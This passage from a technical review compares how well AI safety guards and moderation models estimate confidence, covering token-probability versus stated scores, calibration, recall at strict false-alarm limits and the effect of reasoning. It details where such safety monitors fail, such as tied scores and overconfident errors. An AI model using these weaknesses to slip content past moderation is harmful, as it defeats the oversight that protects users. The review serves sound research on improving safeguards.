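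The number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length, so the software searches only part of them. At each step it follows the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to, for example, 99%. It drops any path whose total probability falls below one in ten million and stops at a maximum length.

The marginal probability ranked texts much better than the simplest score. For Llama Guard 3, the AUROC averaged over categories rose from 0.777 to 0.906 on a synthetic dataset, and from 0.640 to 0.805 on BeaverTails, a public set of labeled responses. The gain for Llama Guard 2 was smaller, from 0.649 to 0.705 on BeaverTails. Much of the improvement probably comes from scoring categories that the guard didn't write.

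The synthetic texts were all designed to violate at least two or three categories, and language models checked the labels. Those results therefore measure how well one harm is distinguished from another more than how well harmful text is distinguished from harmless text. Praharaj and Kasundra didn't report calibration error or compare their search with the method of Inan and colleagues, which runs the guard once per category. That method takes 14 runs for Llama Guard 3's 14 categories, but each run needs only one output token.

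### Predicting how an unfinished answer will continue

All these guards learn from one label per text. A single label works poorly for a service that displays an answer as the model writes it, because the service needs to judge the answer before it is complete. An answer that begins "There are several ways to" may continue with instructions for a crime or with reasons not to commit one.

*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard to predict how often an unfinished answer turns out unsafe. A chat model writes the first 5 to 15 tokens of an answer, then completes the answer 16 times from that point. A separate judge model, CalibEval, labels each completion, and the share labeled unsafe becomes the guard's training target. If 4 of the 16 completions are labeled unsafe, the guard should output 0.25. The training prompts were 3,000 harmful requests.

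At each step, ProbGuard receives an average of the chat model's 50 most likely tokens, weighted by their probabilities, rather than only the token the model chose. This input reflects, for instance, that the model wrote "Sure" but nearly wrote "Sorry". The guard is a fine-tuned Qwen3 8B. Its loss is smallest on average when its output equals the target frequency.

Huang and colleagues compared ProbGuard with 13 other methods on three chat models and three sets of prompts. Each method judged each answer after ten tokens. The table shows averages over the nine combinations of model and prompt set for ProbGuard and four of the other methods. In the table, "True" token refers to the probability a model gives to "True" when asked about the risk, a method that goes back to Kadavath and colleagues.

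| Method | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| ProbGuard | 0.029 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming version | 0.142 | 0.131 |
| Stated probability | 0.183 | 0.196 |
| "True" token | 0.276 | 0.283 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.311 | 0.318 |

ProbGuard had the lowest Brier score in all nine combinations and the lowest ECE in eight. Of the two general methods, the stated probability had a lower ECE than the "True" token in seven of the nine. The "True" token and Llama Guard 3 had higher Brier scores than a constant score of 0.5, which would get at most 0.25 on this test.

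The comparison favors ProbGuard, because the other methods were not trained to predict these frequencies. Llama Guard 3 was designed to classify the text it is given, so it is correct to label a harmless opening "safe" even if half of the possible continuations are unsafe. The training target also seems to matter more than the probability-weighted input. On one of the nine combinations, a version of ProbGuard that read only the chosen tokens had a Brier score of 0.016, compared with 0.014 for the full version and 0.115 for the best of the other methods. A version that doesn't need token probabilities is convenient for developers who rely on commercial models, which return few or none.

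Training on single labels could in principle teach the same probabilities, since the average loss would still be lowest at the true frequency, but each label is a very noisy target. If an opening's true frequency is 0.5, a single label is always off by 0.5, while the unsafe share of 16 completions is typically off by about 0.125. A large model can also memorize that an opening was labeled "unsafe" and learn to output 1 for it, whereas a memorized frequency is still roughly right.

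A frequency also makes testing more precise. With single labels, even a perfect predictor has a Brier score well above zero on uncertain items, and one can check its calibration only by grouping items. Frequencies let one measure the guard's error on each opening, though some noise remains. Targets from 16 completions differed from targets from 128 by a root-mean-square error of 0.071. This is about 0.005 in Brier score, a third of ProbGuard's error on the same model and dataset.

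The frequency is based on what the chat model actually writes, but whether a completion counts as unsafe is still a judgment. Huang and colleagues compared several judges with the labels in one of the datasets. CalibEval flagged 94% of the responses labeled unsafe and 6% of those labeled safe, while GPT-5 flagged nearly 100% of those labeled unsafe and 41% of those labeled safe.

Suppose 20% of an opening's completions are unsafe according to the dataset's labels. If the judges' error rates hold for these completions, CalibEval will flag 0.2 × 0.944 + 0.8 × 0.058 = 24% of them, and GPT-5 will flag 0.2 × 0.996 + 0.8 × 0.414 = 53%. Two guards, each trained and tested with a different one of these judges, could both have an ECE near zero, but with a threshold of 0.5, the CalibEval-trained guard would let the answer continue and the GPT-5-trained guard would stop it.

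## Both scores on the same moderation decisions

Guard models normally give only a token-probability score, so tests of guards can't show whether a stated confidence would do better. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, recorded both scores for the same moderation decisions by six general-purpose open models. For all six, the stated confidence was better calibrated, but the token probability was better at ranking right verdicts ahead of wrong ones.

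### The prompt and the two scores

Hu took 198 to 200 texts from each of seven public benchmarks, about half of them harmful, and kept each benchmark's labels. WildGuard and Aegis contain prompts, including jailbreak attempts, and XSTest mixes safe prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe ones that resemble them. BeaverTails has prompts with chatbot replies, and ToxiChat has conversations. Ethics has descriptions of everyday actions, and ToxiGen has statements about social groups.

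The prompt offers two options, (A) to flag the text and (B) not to flag it. The model replies in a fixed format with a letter and then its confidence as a number from 1 to 10. The token score is the probability of the more likely letter, renormalized over the two options. The stated score is the confidence number rescaled to between 0 and 1. If a model gives (A) a probability of 0.90 and (B) 0.06, and then writes "8", its token score is 0.94 and its stated score is about 0.8.

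Both scores measure confidence in the verdict, not risk. A verdict counts as right if it matches the benchmark's label. To check the labels, Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judge 150 of the texts again. Chance-corrected agreement with the labels was 0.89 for GPT-5.5 and 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.8 overall, but only 0.68 and 0.61 on Aegis, so some of the verdicts counted as errors there may reflect disputable labels.

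### Better calibration, worse ranking

The table gives the results for all seven benchmarks together. Lower is better for both ECE and AURC.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE (token / stated) | AURC (token / stated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.864 | 0.126 / 0.088 | 0.048 / 0.067 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.827 | 0.168 / 0.105 | 0.082 / 0.097 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.795 | 0.195 / 0.086 | 0.096 / 0.102 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.745 | 0.197 / 0.166 | 0.137 / 0.152 |
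| OLMo 2 7B | 0.678 | 0.127 / 0.040 | 0.246 / 0.305 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.536 | 0.368 / 0.189 | 0.300 / 0.329 |

The two findings are compatible because ECE depends mostly on the level of the scores and AURC only on their order. Suppose a model judges 100 texts and gets 80 right. Its token score is 0.99 on 50 texts, where it gets 47 right, and 0.97 on the other 50, where it gets 33 right. Its stated score is always 0.80. The stated score then has an ECE of zero and the token score an ECE of 0.18. But if reviewers take over the half with the lower token scores, the model's error rate on the rest is 6%. Reviewers can't use the stated score to choose which half to take, because it is the same for every text, so the error rate on the rest stays at about 20%.

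The real token scores were too high in much the same way. In a chart in Hu's paper, the models' average confidence is 94% and their average accuracy is 74%. The confidence figure must come from the token scores, although it is labeled as stated confidence. The gap between average confidence and average accuracy, here 0.20, can't exceed the ECE, and the stated scores had an average ECE of only 0.11. The token scores had an average ECE of 0.20, equal to the gap, so they were overconfident at practically every confidence level.

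OLMo 2 comes closest to the invented example. Its stated score had the lowest ECE in the study, but its AURC of 0.305 was hardly better than its error rate of 0.322, the AURC a random order would give on average. A score can be this well calibrated and rank this badly only if it barely varies, so OLMo probably stated a confidence near 0.68 for most texts. Such a score can't be well calibrated on each benchmark separately, because OLMo's error rates imply that it got about 50% of the BeaverTails texts right and 88% of the XSTest ones. Hu reports the stated score's ECE only for the benchmarks combined, where overconfidence on BeaverTails and underconfidence on XSTest can cancel.

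For the other five models, the stated score ranks verdicts nearly as well as the token score. Sorting Qwen2.5 7B's verdicts by the token score lowers the AURC from 0.205, the model's error rate, to 0.096. Sorting by the stated score lowers it to 0.102, which is 94% of the same improvement. For the other four models, the stated score achieves between 78% and 87% of the token score's improvement. Hu also tested sampling five answers and counting how often they agree, which ranked errors worse than both scores for all the models except OLMo.

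The calibration finding is also the better supported of the two. Every stated ECE lies below the 95% confidence interval for the same model's token ECE, but for four of the six models, the stated AURC falls inside the interval for the token AURC or at its edge. Both scores cover the same texts, so overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, but Hu doesn't test the difference directly.

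### How ties affect the comparison

A scale from 1 to 10 puts about 1,400 verdicts into at most ten groups. The AURC then depends on how the software orders the verdicts within each group, which *Safety-Flag* doesn't specify. A finer scale may not help much. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3 32B to label movie reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence from 0 to 100. The model used eight different numbers and wrote 95 more than half of the time.

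Such large groups leave few thresholds to choose from. Setting aside the least confident 23.6% of the verdicts left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next available threshold set aside 39.7%, so a team that needed 98% accuracy would have to check another 16% of the reviews to gain 0.1 percentage points. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports the same difficulty under strict limits on false alarms.

The handling of ties can also determine which score ranks higher. Merdjanovska and colleagues averaged accuracy over every possible share of rejected verdicts, a measure close to AURC except that higher is better. Many researchers compute it by assuming that accuracy rises in a straight line between available thresholds. Across four datasets, this method gave a mean average accuracy of 0.758 for the stated score and 0.723 for the token score. When accuracy was instead held flat until the next available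 threshold, the result for the stated score fell to 0.713, while the result for the token score stayed at 0.723.

Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend the flat version, which is right for a team that applies a fixed threshold. A team that can review a fixed number of items can break ties at random, and its results will usually fall between the two versions. Merdjanovska and colleagues' other measures favored the stated score, which had a lower ECE and an AUROC of 0.661 for separating right verdicts from wrong ones, against 0.623 for the token score. So Hu's finding that token scores rank better doesn't hold for every task. But the tasks in the Merdjanovska study included topics with ten possible labels, and for labels of several tokens the study averaged the log-probabilities, which is noisier than comparing two letters.

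### What a fitted temperature changes

Hu also corrected the token scores by temperature scaling. For each model, Hu fitted one temperature on half of the labeled texts, measured the ECE on the other half, and averaged the results over 20 random splits. The table compares the corrected token scores with the uncorrected stated scores.

| Model | Temperature | Token ECE (before / after) | Stated ECE, uncorrected |
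|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5.9 | 0.125 / 0.038 | 0.088 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.2 | 0.169 / 0.037 | 0.105 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.1 | 0.194 / 0.051 | 0.086 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.7 | 0.198 / 0.035 | 0.166 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.7 | 0.125 / 0.048 | 0.040 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.0 | 0.368 / 0.118 | 0.189 |

These are large corrections. A temperature of 9 turns a score of 0.99 into 0.62. The corrections cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, and the corrected token score had a lower ECE than the stated score for every model except OLMo. The difference for OLMo means little, since even a perfectly calibrated score would show an ECE of 0.02 to 0.03 on a test set of about 700 texts.

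This comparison uses labeled data to correct only the token scores. The stated scores take only ten values, so a developer could correct them too by replacing each value with the share of verdicts that were right when the model wrote it. That would probably bring the stated ECE close to the noise level as well, but it couldn't separate verdicts that share a value. So when labels are available, the reason to prefer the token score is its better ranking, which temperature scaling doesn't change. Without labels, the stated score is the better estimate of how often these models are right.

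Llama's ECE stayed at 0.118 because its scores leaned toward "harmful" as well as being too extreme. It flagged 85% of the harmless texts and missed only 8% of the harmful ones. Hu also computed the ECE separately for each kind of text. Llama's token score had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful texts and 0.730 on harmless ones. OLMo had the opposite pattern, with 0.310 on harmful texts and 0.063 on harmless ones.

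These separate figures show whether a model leans toward calling texts harmful or harmless, but they are a poor test of calibration. Suppose a model flags 100 texts as harmful with a confidence of 0.7, and 70 of them are harmful, so it is perfectly calibrated. It is right on all 70 harmful texts and wrong on all 30 harmless ones, so the separate ECEs are 0.3 and 0.7.

### When harmful texts are rare

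Half of the texts in *Safety-Flag* are harmful, and the calibration of either score depends on that share. Gemma flags 92.5% of the harmful texts and 27.2% of the harmless ones, so about 77% of its flags are right. If only 1% of the texts were harmful, as on a service with mostly ordinary traffic, about 3% of its flags would be right at the same error rates. A confidence of 0.77 in a flag would be far too high, whether it came from a token probability or a written number. The developer would need to correct the scores for the traffic the model receives.

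Hu compares the models' weighted error under different shares of harmful texts and different weights for a miss. OLMo has the lowest weighted error when harmful texts are rare, because it raises few false alarms, but flagging nothing would do better in every case where OLMo beats the other models. For example, if 5% of the texts are harmful and both kinds of error have a weight of 1, OLMo's weighted error is 0.95 × 0.098 + 0.05 × 0.541 = 0.12 per text, compared with 0.05 for a service that flags nothing. Choosing the more likely of two letters is equivalent to using a risk threshold of 0.5, which is too low when harmful texts are rare. A developer who keeps the probability of (A) can raise the threshold.

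### Swapping the letters

In the main experiment, (A) always meant "flag". For four of the models and three of the benchmarks, Hu swapped the letters and compared the error rates. In four of the twelve combinations, a model that had mostly raised false alarms mostly missed harmful texts after the swap, or the reverse. The table lists those four combinations and two others, with the share of false alarms first and the share of misses second.

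| Model and benchmark | (A) means "flag" | (B) means "flag" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, Ethics | 0.26 / 0.06 | 0.04 / 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 9B, WildGuard | 0.25 / 0.12 | 0.06 / 0.30 |
| OLMo 2 7B, Ethics | 0.03 / 0.80 | 0.73 / 0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B, WildGuard | 0.05 / 0.33 | 0.31 / 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, XSTest | 0.97 / 0.00 | 0.33 / 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ethics | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.42 / 0.17 |

On the Ethics texts, OLMo chose (B) about 89% of the time when it meant "don't flag" and about 85% of the time when it meant "flag", so its choice depended more on the letter than on the text. Llama's accuracy on XSTest rose from about 52% to 82% after the letters were swapped, but it still tended toward false alarms, so it isn't one of the four reversals. OLMo and Llama had the most lopsided errors in the main results, and part of that imbalance therefore came from a preference for one letter. Rewording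 the instructions without swapping the letters had less effect, with one reversal in twelve.

Hu reports only the verdicts for this test, not the confidence scores, so we don't know whether stated confidence drops when a letter preference determines the verdict. If it does, that would be an advantage over the token score. Llama's very high token ECE might also be much lower with the letters swapped. A developer can average the scores over both orders, as Cruz and colleagues did with the census questions. To do this with stated confidence, the developer first has to convert each answer to a risk score, because the two runs may give opposite verdicts.

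### Four guard models on the same texts

Hu ran four guards on six of the benchmarks, leaving out Ethics because guards aren't meant to judge everyday morality. The guards don't output verbalized confidence, so the table uses token scores throughout. Its first row is the average of the six general-purpose models.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 | 0.140 |
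| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 | 0.083 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 | 0.069 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 | 0.094 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 | 0.174 |

All four guards raised fewer false alarms and had a lower ECE than the average general-purpose model. Still, none was close to perfectly calibrated, which matches what Liu and colleagues found on other benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma missed many harmful texts. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so it wasn't built to catch many of the texts it missed, and its confidence is little help in identifying them.

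WildGuard and Aegis have an advantage here because their training data overlap with the benchmarks of the same names. Without the overlapping cases, the guards' average ECE is 0.13. The general-purpose average also includes Llama's unusually poor results. Qwen2.5 32B had an ECE of about 0.14 on the same six benchmarks. It missed about 9% of the harmful texts, fewer than any guard, but wrongly flagged about 20% of the harmless texts, slightly more than the guard with the most false alarms.

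Hu also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason before it answers. Its accuracy was 0.815 and its token ECE was 0.109, so its average token confidence was at most 0.924. Reasoning pushed the token score to nearly 1 in Jang and colleagues' study of intensive-care patients, but Hu's result shows that this doesn't always happen. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, another reasoning model, returned no token probabilities, so Hu could record only its verdicts and stated confidence.

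### Combining the scores to decide what people review

The two scores have different weaknesses, so a moderation team could use both. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to predict whether a language model's verdict is right. A person reviews the case if the predicted chance of a right verdict is too low.

The language model answers with one digit: 0 for "no", 1 for "yes", 2 if the evidence is insufficient, and 3 if the policy doesn't settle the case. It also states its confidence from 0 to 100 and picks a verbal level from "very low" to "very high". The software derives several features from the token probabilities at the digit's position, including the highest probability, the gap between the top two, and the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread. It also uses the stated confidence and two markers for the digits 2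 and 3 as features. Ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large weights, combines the features into one score, and a further step calibrates it. When the answer is 2 or 3, the software asks again and allows only "yes" or "no", so that there is a verdict to check.

Bachar and colleagues compared the combination with single token measures on two datasets. On English texts from OpenAI's moderation dataset, the combination separated right verdicts from wrong ones better than the best single measure for all seven models. AUROC rose from 0.836 to 0.935 for GPT-4o mini, but by only 0.002 for GPT-4o. On short videos in 12 languages, the combination had a higher AUROC for three of nine models and a lower AUROC for the other six. Most of the losses were tiny, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite dropped from 0.752 to 0.683. Each video test contained only 45 wrong verdicts, so the smaller differences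 could easily be due to chance.

Bachar and colleagues removed one group of features at a time to see which mattered. On the texts, removing the token features usually raised costs the most. Removing the stated confidence raised them by roughly 5% to 15%, so it adds information that the token probabilities don't contain. The markers for missing evidence and unclear policy also helped, mainly with two of the Gemini models. But the full combination cut costs by 29% to 71% compared with the best single token measure, so stated confidence accounts for only a modest part of the gain. Much of the rest may come from training on about 3,500 labeled examples, which a single measure with a threshold doesn't get. The study has no baseline that uses stated confidence alone.

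*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also provides evidence that the two scores carry different information. After both scores were recalibrated, stated confidence still helped predict when a model would decline to answer. The experiments by Bachar and colleagues are more direct evidence for moderation, because predicting that a model will abstain is a different task from predicting that it will be wrong.

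The savings that Bachar and colleagues report need a correction. They assume that a review costs about 64% as much as a mistake that gets through. For GPT-4o mini on the texts, they report a cost of $38 for the combination, $132 for the best token measure and $127 for trusting every verdict. When a reviewer catches a mistake, their formula includes only the cost of the review, but it then also subtracts the cost of the mistake, so it counts the saving twice.

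The published F1 scores and review counts give a rough estimate of how many mistakes reviewers would catch. The test set contained 135 wrong verdicts. The combination sent 148 verdicts to reviewers, about 100 of them wrong, while the best token measure sent 331, about 113 of them wrong. With the combination, reviewers would therefore catch almost as many mistakes in fewer than half as many reviews. Reviews and missed mistakes together cost about $122 with the combination and about $220 with the token measure. At these prices, reviewing pays for itself only if more than 64% of the reviewed verdicts are wrong. With the combination, about 67% are wrong, so it saves roughly $5 compared with having no reviewers.

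## Catching unsafe text with few false alarms

Hu's ranking comparison, which favored token scores, averaged over every cutoff. A filter that automatically blocks text uses a single cutoff, which must be strict because nearly all the text it checks is safe. *Reasoning's Razor*, by Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, compares token and stated scores at a cutoff that flags at most 1% of safe texts. It also tests how each score changes when the model reasons in writing before giving a verdict.

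If a service receives a million safe messages a day, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of them blocks 10,000 legitimate requests, and some companies aim for a much lower rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that Anthropic's two-stage filter for Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a refusal rate of 0.05% in a month-long trial on real traffic. The first stage uses little compute and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a stronger classifier, so it can raise many more false alarms than a filter that makes the final decision.

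A company may also accept many false alarms when a single miss could be catastrophic. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked. It expected this to send many legitimate users' questions to a less capable model.

The default cutoff of 0.5 is usually far too loose for a filter. At that cutoff, Alibaba's QwQ-32B with reasoning caught 79.2% of unsafe texts but also flagged 17.3% of safe ones. When Chegini and colleagues raised the cutoff to meet the 1% limit on false alarms, the model caught only 8.1% of unsafe texts.

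### The same models with reasoning on and off

The study ran nine models on four sets of user prompts and five sets of chatbot responses, with about 8,500 texts labeled safe and 5,500 labeled unsafe. Each model judged the texts with and without written reasoning. Five are ordinary assistants, which reasoned only when the prompt asked them to. Three, including QwQ-32B, reason by default, so the researchers inserted an empty block of reasoning for the runs without it. The ninth is a version of Llama 3 8B that the researchers fine-tuned on safety labels and written reasoning.

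To get the token score, the software appends the start of a structured answer, `{"classification": "`, and reads the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" at the next position. With reasoning on, the software appends this prefix after the model writes its reasoning. In a check on Qwen2.5 32B, the two labels together had at least 95% of the probability with and without reasoning, so renormalizing hardly changed the scores.

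Reasoning lowered the token score's recall at a 1% false-alarm rate for all nine models. The fine-tuned Llama model fell from 40.0% to 13.8%, while Qwen2.5 14B fell only from 32.6% to 30.4%.

These figures are probably higher than a deployed filter would achieve with the same models. Each dataset had its own cutoff, set on the same texts used to measure recall, whereas a filter must use one cutoff, chosen in advance, for all its traffic. The 1% limit allowed only about nine false alarms per dataset on average, so a few safe texts with unusually high risk scores could change a result considerably.

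### Token and stated scores from QwQ-32B

Chegini and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on QwQ-32B, using a prompt that asks for a verdict and then for the confidence, from 0 to 100, that the verdict is right. They don't describe how they turned this confidence into a risk score, but they can't have scored a confident "safe" the same as a confident "unsafe", because the stated scores correlate strongly with the token scores. The table shows the percentage of unsafe texts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate, with averages weighted by dataset size.

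| Texts | Token, no reasoning | Token, reasoning | Stated, no reasoning | Stated, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation, prompts | 23.2 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 29.0 |
| ToxicChat, prompts | 46.8 | 25.8 | 25.8 | 28.3 |
| WildGuard, prompts | 54.1 | 33.4 | 35.4 | 36.6 |
| Aegis, prompts | 39.7 | 31.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| WildGuard, responses | 21.1 | 13.8 | 0.0 | 7.2 |
| BeaverTails, responses | 20.0 | 7.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
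| HarmBench, responses | 10.6 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SafeRLHF, responses | 7.4 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| XSTest, responses | 94.9 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 42.3 |
| Average | 30.6 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 15.5 |

Without reasoning, the token score caught three times as many unsafe texts as the stated score. The stated score caught no unsafe texts in any of the five sets of responses. With reasoning, it still caught none in Aegis, BeaverTails, HarmBench and SafeRLHF.

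The paper concludes that token scores do substantially better in both modes, but its averages support this only without reasoning. With reasoning, the averages are close, at 16.8% and 15.5%, and the stated score does better on the OpenAI, ToxicChat and WildGuard prompts. The token score without reasoning beats the stated score with reasoning on every dataset except OpenAI's, so a developer who can switch reasoning off has less reason to use the stated score.

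Switching to the study's main prompt, which doesn't ask for a confidence number, barely changed token recall without reasoning (to 31.7%) but halved it with reasoning (to 8.1%).

### How ties block a strict cutoff

The paper suggests that stated scores fail at strict false-alarm limits because they take only a few values. Suppose a model scores 1,000 safe texts and 200 unsafe ones, and gives the highest risk score, 100, to 40 of the safe texts and 160 of the unsafe ones. A cutoff of 100 flags those 40 safe texts, a false-alarm rate of 4%. A 1% limit allows only ten false alarms, and a higher cutoff flags nothing, so recall at that limit is zero. At a 4% limit, recall would be 80%.

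The filter could flag a random quarter of the tied texts, which would catch about 40 unsafe ones and raise about ten false alarms. But it would let through three-quarters of the texts that the model rated most dangerous. A finer score does better if it tends to rank the unsafe texts in the tied group above the safe ones. One way to get such a score is to average over the numbers the model might have written.

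Models often give many answers the same score near the top of the scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer exam, math and trivia-style questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used between 15 and 28 different numbers, and its three most common numbers covered 78% to 92% of its answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68.4% of its answers, and only 79% of those were right. Since its overall accuracy was 78%, about two-thirds of its errors had a stated confidence of 100. No cutoff on the stated number can separate those errors from the right answers that also got 100.

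A finer scale is unlikely to solve this. Dai and Wang found that confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better on a 0–20 scale than on a 0–100 scale. When they restricted the scale to 60–100, the models' scores still clustered near the top.

Ties are the most likely explanation for the zeros in the table, but Chegini and colleagues didn't count QwQ's distinct scores or measure recall after breaking ties. A zero can have other causes. For example, the fine-tuned Llama model's token score had zero recall on HarmBench and XSTest when the model reasoned.

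The stated and token scores can rank texts similarly overall but catch different shares of unsafe text at a strict cutoff. Their rank correlation on QwQ's verdicts averaged 0.86 without reasoning and 0.81 with it. On HarmBench it was 0.91 without reasoning, yet the token score caught 10.6% of the unsafe responses and the stated score caught none. This can happen because the correlation covers the whole list of texts, while the results at a strict cutoff depend on the order of the few at the top. For example, randomly shuffling the top 100 texts in a list of 1,000 gives an order that still has a correlation of about 0.999 with the original.

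### How reasoning makes errors look certain

Chegini and colleagues tested how reasoning changes the token score by cutting the reasoning off after each token, appending the prefix, and reading the probability of "Unsafe". One harmless prompt asks for a script for a 60-second YouTube video about making money with AI tools. The probability began at 9% and fell to almost zero as the model described the request as a creative project. Then the model wrote "However" and began to discuss viewers who might fall for scams and get-rich-quick schemes. The probability ended at 99%, although the model had received no new information about the prompt.

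The average probability of "Unsafe" across all the false alarms in a dataset rose steadily as the reasoning went on. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because false alarms are by definition texts whose probability ends above 0.5. The distribution of all the scores is more informative. Without reasoning, the fine-tuned Llama model gave many of its wrong verdicts scores between 0.3 and 0.7. With reasoning, most of its scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those for its wrong verdicts.

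Na (2026) points out in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* that recall at a fixed false-alarm rate depends only on the order of the scores. Extreme scores are therefore not harmful by themselves, but recall falls when safe texts move up among the clearly unsafe ones.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 safe texts are borderline. Without reasoning, the model gives them scores between 0.4 and 0.6 and gives clearly unsafe texts about 0.9, so a cutoff of 0.8 separates the two groups. With reasoning, it correctly clears 80 of the borderline texts but wrongly flags the other 20, with scores as close to 1 as those of the clearly unsafe texts. At a cutoff of 0.5, the model makes fewer mistakes with reasoning than without it. But if only ten false alarms are allowed, the cutoff has to rise into the group of scores near 1, and the filter misses many of the clearly unsafe texts.

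With Qwen2.5 14B, for example, reasoning reduced false alarms at the default cutoff from 1,762 to 954 and raised accuracy from 79.4% to 81.9%. But recall fell slightly at a 1% false alarm limit, which allows only about 85 false alarms across all the datasets.

Reasoning can help at a strict cutoff if it leaves very few false alarms at the default cutoff. The study also had models check whether answers were faithful to a source document. On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, QwQ with reasoning wrongly flagged 2.4% of the faithful answers at the default cutoff. With the false alarm rate held to 1%, it caught 70.6% of the unfaithful answers with reasoning and 26.6% without.

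*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested why the token probability becomes so extreme, using models that answer questions about images. The paper's explanation is that the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so the probability of the final answer measures its consistency with that reasoning. Jang and colleagues also found that it measures this consistency in predictions of patients' deaths.

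To test this, they took 3,900 questions on which the model's reasoning mentioned its final answer, replaced each mention with a placeholder, and recomputed the answer's probability. They measured how well the probability ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. Hiding the answer in the reasoning raised the score to 0.475, while hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The answers stayed the same, so the gain came entirely from better confidence scores. On math questions about images, the results were less clear because hiding random tokens made the ranking much worse.

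Na reports an even larger gap between guards that reason and guards that don't. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a small classifier that outputs only labels caught 44.8% of harmful texts, while a guard that reasons first caught 10.1%. But the two guards have different architectures and pretraining, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. In a fairer comparison of overall accuracy, Na trained the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model with and without reasoning, and the average F1 scores were nearly equal (81.35 and 81.42).

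### Averaging the token scores from both modes

Chegini and colleagues also averaged the token scores obtained with and without reasoning. On the faithfulness task, QwQ's recall at a 1% false alarm rate was 51.8% without reasoning, 39.2% with reasoning and 58.0% with the average. For a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, averaging raised recall from 51.3% without reasoning to 55.9%.

A short calculation suggests why this works. If reasoning pushes its score to almost exactly 0 or 1, and s is the score without reasoning, the average is

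s / 2 if the reasoning concludes "safe", and (1 + s) / 2 if it concludes "unsafe"

Averaging the scores with and without reasoning ranks every text the model flags after reasoning above every text it clears. Within each group, the score without reasoning restores the fine ranking that reasoning destroyed. QwQ's accuracy fits this account, since the average reaches 86.0%, close to the 85.8% with reasoning and above the 81.4% without it.

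The method should therefore help most when reasoning improves the verdicts, but reasoning often didn't improve them on the safety texts. Among the five models with published averages for those texts, averaging raised recall for three, by at most 1.3 percentage points, and lowered it for two, compared with the score without reasoning. For Qwen2.5 32B, recall fell from 36.1% to 33.0%. A filter for unsafe text would spend extra computation on reasoning and gain almost no recall.

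Changing the instructions helped more with reasoning than without it. With reasoning, QwQ's recall on ToxicChat rose from 21.5% to 40.1% when the prompt told it to answer "Unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. But across the datasets, the models generally still did better without reasoning. For example, asking Llama 3 8B to argue both sides before deciding raised its recall on Aegis from 15.9% to about 21%, but its recall without reasoning was 44.0%.

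### Why other studies find that reasoning helps

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same base models on trivia, science and math questions. Each model answered a question and then chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models did better on every calibration metric in 33 of 36 comparisons. The published results for two of them, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical, so six of the comparisons may rest on a copying error.

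One of the safer comparisons is between Qwen2.5 32B and a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Both answered about 72% of TriviaQA questions correctly. Reasoning mostly corrected the level of the stated confidence scores. Their ECE was 0.042 for the reasoning version and 0.129 for the ordinary one, while their AUROC was only slightly higher with reasoning, at 0.782 against 0.769.

Yoon and colleagues then removed parts of the reasoning to see which mattered. Without the passages in which the model considered alternatives and backtracked, the ECE rose to 0.161. When they removed only expressions of doubt such as "I think" and "maybe", the ECE rose to 0.109, but the AUROC improved to 0.837. The model then gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and the answers at 95% were usually right. A score with two values can have a good AUROC, but it leaves almost no choice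 of cutoff for a filter.

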